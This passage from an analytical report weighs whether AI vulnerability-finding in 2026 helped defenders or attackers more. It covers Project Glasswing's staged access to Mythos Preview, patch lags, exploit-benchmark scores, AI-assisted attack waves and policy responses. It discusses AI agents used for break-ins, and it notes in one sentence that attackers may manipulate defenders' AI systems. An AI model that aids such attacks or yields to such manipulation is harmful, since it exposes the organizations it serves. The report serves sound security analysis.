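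A lag of several months is useful only if fixes reach users within it. Lohn and Jackson's older data fit a curve in which, every 100 days, half of the machines still lacking a typical patch install it. Suppose defenders start searching for flaws the day a new closed model appears, and take 60 days to find, confirm and fix one. The table shows how many machines would have the fix when an equally capable open-weight model arrives.

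| Head start | Days left for installation | Machines with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 19% |
| 4 months | 60 | 34% |
| 7 months | 150 | 65% |
| 10 months | 240 | 81% |

A browser that updates itself every week would do much better, and an industrial controller would do much worse. The 60-day figure is invented, and the backlog of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects suggests that many flaws take longer to fix.

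Moonshot says it does not want its open models to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. In the table, a three-month head start protects 19 percent of machines. Z.ai's delay would add two weeks for installation, which raises that share to about 26 percent.

The length of the head start also depends on who can use the closed model. Organizations in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview from April and, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A small company outside the program had to wait for a weaker public model, or for an open one that attackers got on the same day. During the head start, the company's protection came mostly from installing fixes that others had written.

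If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, one could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. GPT-6 Astra is one of the two models that solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. This date is extrapolated from a handful of models, and the longer lag on simulated networks suggests it could be later. An organization that plans its security work around the four-month lag would have to finish most of its urgent patching within that time after each major closed release.

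## Who gains first

Cheaper bug-finding could reduce the total damage from break-ins and still leave most organizations worse off. In a hypothetical economy, break-ins cost 100 well-funded organizations an average of $1 million a year each and 900 small ones an average of $20,000 each. If AI cuts the well-funded organizations' losses by 30 percent and doubles the small ones' losses, total losses fall from $118 million to $106 million a year.

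| | Yearly losses before | Yearly losses after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 well-funded organizations | $100 million | $70 million |
| 900 small organizations | $18 million | $36 million |
| Total | $118 million | $106 million |

Total losses fall by 10 percent, but nine in ten organizations lose more than before. The order of events also matters, because better defenses in 2029 will not undo the theft of records in 2026.

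### The case for large software owners

Companies such as Google and Microsoft can search their own source code for vulnerabilities, fix them and send the fixes to every customer. They also have more computing power and security staff than most attackers. Guo and colleagues expected AI companies to give defenders early access to new models, which would add to these advantages.

The firms that Murphy and Stone call "leading-edge organizations" expect governments to attack them, so they already pay for expensive defenses. Some also employ researchers to find flaws in other companies' software. When a better tool appears, these firms have people who can start using it within weeks.

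Resources do not guarantee good security, however. Attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed an "inadequate" security culture. Even a well-run software maker depends on customers to install its fixes.

### The case for attackers

An attacker can try a new tool without anyone's approval and without testing it against a customer's other systems. Guo and colleagues add that attackers care most about scale, whereas defenders need reliability. An agent that breaks into 1 in 200 targets at $3 per attempt costs $600 per success, which is profitable if the average victim yields more. A tool that installs updates correctly 199 times out of 200 is far more reliable, but a hospital that used it for 1,000 updates a year could expect five faulty installations, any of which might stop a system that patients depend on.

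Zhuo and colleagues describe a typical attacker who wants money, has good technical skills and mainly lacks human labor. This attacker doesn't need any particular victim, so they can profit from an agent that fails often by using it against thousands of companies.

Attackers can also reuse much of what defenders build. Guo and colleagues list defensive abilities that also have offensive uses. A program that reconstructs source code helps defenders study malware and attackers study commercial products. An agent that installs patches automatically could also install malware. Defensive research therefore tends to help both sides, but only defenders have to wait for a rollout before they benefit.

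This argument is strongest when many targets have known, unfixed flaws. It is weaker for new flaws in well-maintained software, where the owner can search for them first. It also depends on attackers being able to get a capable model, which Anthropic tried to prevent in April 2026.

### The case for a divided gain

Murphy and Stone think asking whether attackers or defenders gain is too broad, because most companies do not resemble Google. The organizations they call "trailing-edge" run old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. In a UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

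A shortage of skilled intruders once protected such firms, but AI can now do much of an intruder's work. It also lets less skilled people attempt attacks and may make attackers harder to identify, since investigators often recognize a group by its working hours, habits and reused code.

Hospitals are particularly slow to deploy security fixes, and Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days. At that pace, a hospital would still be exposed more than a year after a software maker used AI to find and repair a flaw.

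Some of the delay is outside the organization's control. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But makers of industrial controls and network equipment had built the library into their products, so their customers had to wait for new versions. Murphy and Stone say the wait lasted weeks, and some customers never got a fix because the maker had gone out of business.

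AI could help these organizations as well. An agent that keeps an accurate list of a company's software might have found the application that Equifax overlooked. An audit years before the breach had recommended automated patching and a better inventory, but Equifax had not finished the work when the intruders arrived. Companies that wait for an attack before investing may also have to compete with everyone else for the same specialists.

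### A dangerous transition

In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predict that defense will "probably" benefit eventually, but that "a few years of constant hacks" may come first.

The essay sorts systems by how easily their owners can verify and fix flaws. Flaws in phones, browsers and major internet services are fairly easy to verify and fix. Household devices and industrial equipment may have flaws that are easy to find but impossible to patch. In large cloud systems, thousands of interacting services make it hard to tell whether a suspected flaw is real. Schneier and Raghavan advise putting equipment that nobody can patch behind a strict, regularly updated firewall. This protects the owner without a fix, but somebody still has to set up and maintain the firewall.

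In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security), Schneier argues that defenders could gain in the long run because a fix removes a flaw permanently, while an attacker who loses an exploit has to find another. He also expects software makers to run AI searches before release, so that new programs ship without easily found flaws. Several things could prevent this. AI may stay worse at writing reliable patches than at finding flaws, customers may still be slow to install patches, and attackers may learn to manipulate the defenders' own AI systems.

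*Vulnerabilities and exploits* makes a similar forecast and places the difficult period in 2026 and 2027, because patches reach users slowly. Evidence from 2026 can show whether the transition is dangerous, but not whether defenders win afterwards.

### Who got Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026 with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All twelve organizations are based in the United States. According to Mosk, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. IBM announced in May that it had joined.

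Members could use the model to search their own products and open-source software. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent bug hunters did not get access either.

The length of the head start depends on what counts as a comparable model and who could use it.

| Event | Time after the launch |
|---|---|
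| Many partners begin using Mythos Preview | Several weeks before |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 16 days |
| Anthropic adds about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries | 8 weeks |
| GLM-5.3's weights become public | About 5 months |

Schneier doubted that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* points out that the UK AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, to be comparable. The two models performed similarly at first on the institute's simulated company network. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to figures Mosk collected. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview built 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 built 120.

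GPT-5.5 was also less useful to attackers than those scores suggest, because its public version restricted risky security work. OpenAI offered a less restricted version only to vetted security professionals. An attacker who wanted similar ability without a company watching probably had to wait for GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The launch partners therefore had about two weeks after the launch before the public got a somewhat weaker model, and about five months before anyone could download a similar one.

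Organizations that joined the program in June had a head start of about three months. A hospital outside the program had no head start of its own, but it could install its suppliers' fixes.

### What early access fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them.

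Mosk provides the best evidence on what happened next, using public records of 177,104 vulnerabilities. Before the launch, the 13 named member firms each disclosed an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month. Afterwards, each disclosed about 36 more a month than it would have if its disclosures had changed at the same rate as those of Chinese firms. The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the increase did not come mainly from trivial bugs.

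The median time between reserving a vulnerability's catalog number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just publishing old reports. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, which suggests the teams were finding them with the new model.

The size of the effect is less certain. Mosk also compared the members with 26 large firms outside China, including banks, chipmakers and security companies. The members' disclosures rose only about 40 percent relative to these firms, and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison stops in May, because some of the 26 may have joined in June. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, at about 27 and 68 percent. Still, other large firms may have gained much of the same benefit from AI tools that anyone could buy.

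The extra work did not slow the members down, at least for flaws they disclosed. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers. The time members took to fix the reported flaws probably did not rise by more than about 13 percent. Makers of Linux systems also kept shipping fixes for members' flaws in a median of one day. But these figures leave out flaws that nobody had fixed or disclosed yet, which may have been most of the 10,000.

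Open-source projects fared worse. By late May they had patched few of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to understand why. According to Garrity, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixes across 113 projects by September, an average of fewer than two each.

Some of the benefit apparently reached firms outside the program because human bug hunters turned to their software. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a vulnerability in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They seem to have moved to avoid competing with Mythos Preview. Part of the drop may have begun before the launch, and the numbers are small because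 the typical researcher finds few flaws.

### Whether attackers used the new flaws

Publishing more flaws gives attackers more to work with. In Mosk's data, the share of members' vulnerabilities exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4 percent, relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 10 of 500 published flaws one month and 10 of 1,000 the next, the share halves but users are no safer.

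Mosk calls even the fall in the share only suggestive, because a sample of just 13 member firms can make the estimate look more precise than it is. The number of exploited flaws is also hard to interpret because members' products had only about four zero-days a month, and intruders had probably prepared many of those before the launch. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks on members' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

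Public exploit code, however, increased roughly in line with disclosures. Much of it comes from researchers demonstrating flaws, many of which are never used in an attack. The code poses little risk to an organization that installs fixes quickly, but one that takes 471 days to install them is exposed to a growing supply of it.

Attacks on neglected equipment may also take a long time to appear in the records. The first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after a flaw was published for products of Chinese firms, mostly routers and cameras, and on the day of publication for products of Glasswing members. A cheap router's flaw disclosed in September 2026 might not be recorded as exploited until March 2027. The good results so far are therefore mainly evidence about closely monitored software.

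### The attacks of 2026

Attackers started to use AI in ways that defenders noticed. In May, Google reported a zero-day exploit that an attacker had developed with AI. A single case doesn't show how often this happened.

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that officials described in the autumn were less sophisticated. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks affected organizations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used red-teaming software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC saw the main change in the attacks' speed, scale, persistence and cost. None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers no new abilities.

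Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, yet officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026)). The two statements are compatible because attackers had become busier, but mainly with flaws and mistakes that organizations could have dealt with long before.

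Japan saw a sharper increase. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month (fewer than 7 a day) in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

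### More attacks and more damage

These reports measure different things, and none gives a total for the damage. The FBI's warning concerns targeting, which includes failed attempts. Japan's figure counts breach reports, some of which may be minor. Some of the NCSC's incidents caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later use, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

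Total damage is the number of attempts times the success rate times the average loss. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, succeed in 2 percent and cause an average loss of $100,000, for a total of $2 million. With AI, they make 10,000 attempts. Because they now try almost everyone, only 0.5 percent succeed, and most of the new victims are small organizations, which lowers the average loss to $50,000. Attempts have risen tenfold and break-ins from 20 to 50, but damage has risen only 25 percent, to $2.5 million.

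A few severe attacks can matter more than thousands of minor ones, so a quiet year can end with one very costly incident. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses in 2017, but its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, according to Murphy and Stone. Criminals' income is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do.

AI's share of the increase is uncertain too. Observers think AI played a part in many of the Japanese breaches, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest. A break-in at one shared supplier could also raise the count by leading hundreds of its customers to file reports. And an agent that runs standard hacking tools may leave much the same traces as a person running them from a script.

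The British rise began at about the time GLM-5.3's weights became public, so open models are an obvious possible cause. But the NCSC also blamed resold access to closed models and the spread of ready-made attack software. Any of these could have caused much of the rise without the others. The agency's chief blamed long-tolerated vulnerabilities, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* says that buying "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed. A company with old, unpatched systems would have been vulnerable without AI, though attackers might have taken longer to notice it.

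The events of 2026 best fit the view that defenders and attackers gained in different areas. Large software owners gained first, starting around March, when they got better at finding new flaws in their own products. Attackers' most visible gain came in September, against organizations with familiar weaknesses. The evidence for the attackers' side is thinner because public accounts contain little information about the victims' size or budgets. Records of losses by type of organization would do more to resolve this uncertainty than another count of attacks.

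### Policies that change the order

**Staged access** gives chosen defenders a new model before everyone else. It makes most sense to start with the maintainers of widely used software, because one fix can protect millions of users. A hospital with the same model could find flaws in its suppliers' products but usually could not fix them. How much hospitals benefit depends on whether maintainers finish their fixes and hospitals can install them before attackers get a similar model.

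The choice of members also determines who falls behind. Mosk compares Glasswing's exclusions to an export control set by a private company. Chinese firms had only weaker AI models of their own. Attackers already use flaws in Chinese routers to build large networks of infected devices, so barring a router's maker from the best defensive tools may leave its customers and the targets of those networks less safe. But there is also a reason to exclude the maker, since giving it access could help the Chinese government's hackers.

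Zhuo and colleagues propose a different kind of restricted access. Defenders would train highly capable attack agents, keep them inside closely audited test networks, and use the results to train agents that can only defend. This would let defenders study new attacks before criminals use them. An agent that can only defend is hard to make, though, because the ability to find and prove a flaw is useful for both attack and defense.

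**Funding for maintainers** addresses the slow step in open-source software. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised up to $100 million in free model use and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. In the invented Firefox example, maintainers spent $2,864 on each vulnerability. At that price, $4 million would cover about 1,400 vulnerabilities, fewer than the 1,596 Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects by May. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the patches installed.

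More money would not always help right away, because a new reviewer needs time to learn an unfamiliar program. Schneier suggests sharing the cost more widely. Companies that use the same software could pool their findings, or pay whoever finds a flaw and writes the patch. Otherwise, each company pays to repeat much of the same search.

**Liability** would make neglecting security more expensive. When a company loses customers' data, the customers often bear part of the cost. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost it $200,000 and its customers $1 million. It would pay up to $10,000 a year to remove the risk if it counted only its own losses, and up to $60,000 if it had to compensate its customers in full. California already lets consumers sue over some breaches if a company failed to take reasonable security measures.

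The threat of a lawsuit works best on a company that can afford to improve its security. A small clinic with no security staff may be unable to respond, and a large judgment could close it. Making software suppliers liable would put more of the cost on firms that can fix the product. But volunteers who give their code away might stop if they faced the same liability.

Update rules could shorten the time that a published fix helps attackers. A government could require device makers to supply security fixes for a minimum number of years, or require hospitals to install urgent ones by a deadline. But a hospital that skips testing to meet a deadline might disable its own equipment. A fast, well-tested way to undo a bad update would make short deadlines safer.

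In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron imagine customers using AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software on their networks without waiting for the supplier. License agreements would have to allow this, and someone would have to be responsible for faulty patches. Large companies could probably build such a system first, so small ones would need to buy it as a service or get it from their suppliers.

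Disclosure rules also affect who learns of a flaw first. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to a government ministry within two days, and has barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. The ban gives makers time to repair a flaw before criminals read about it, but the reporting rule lets the Chinese government learn of flaws before users in other countries can fix them.
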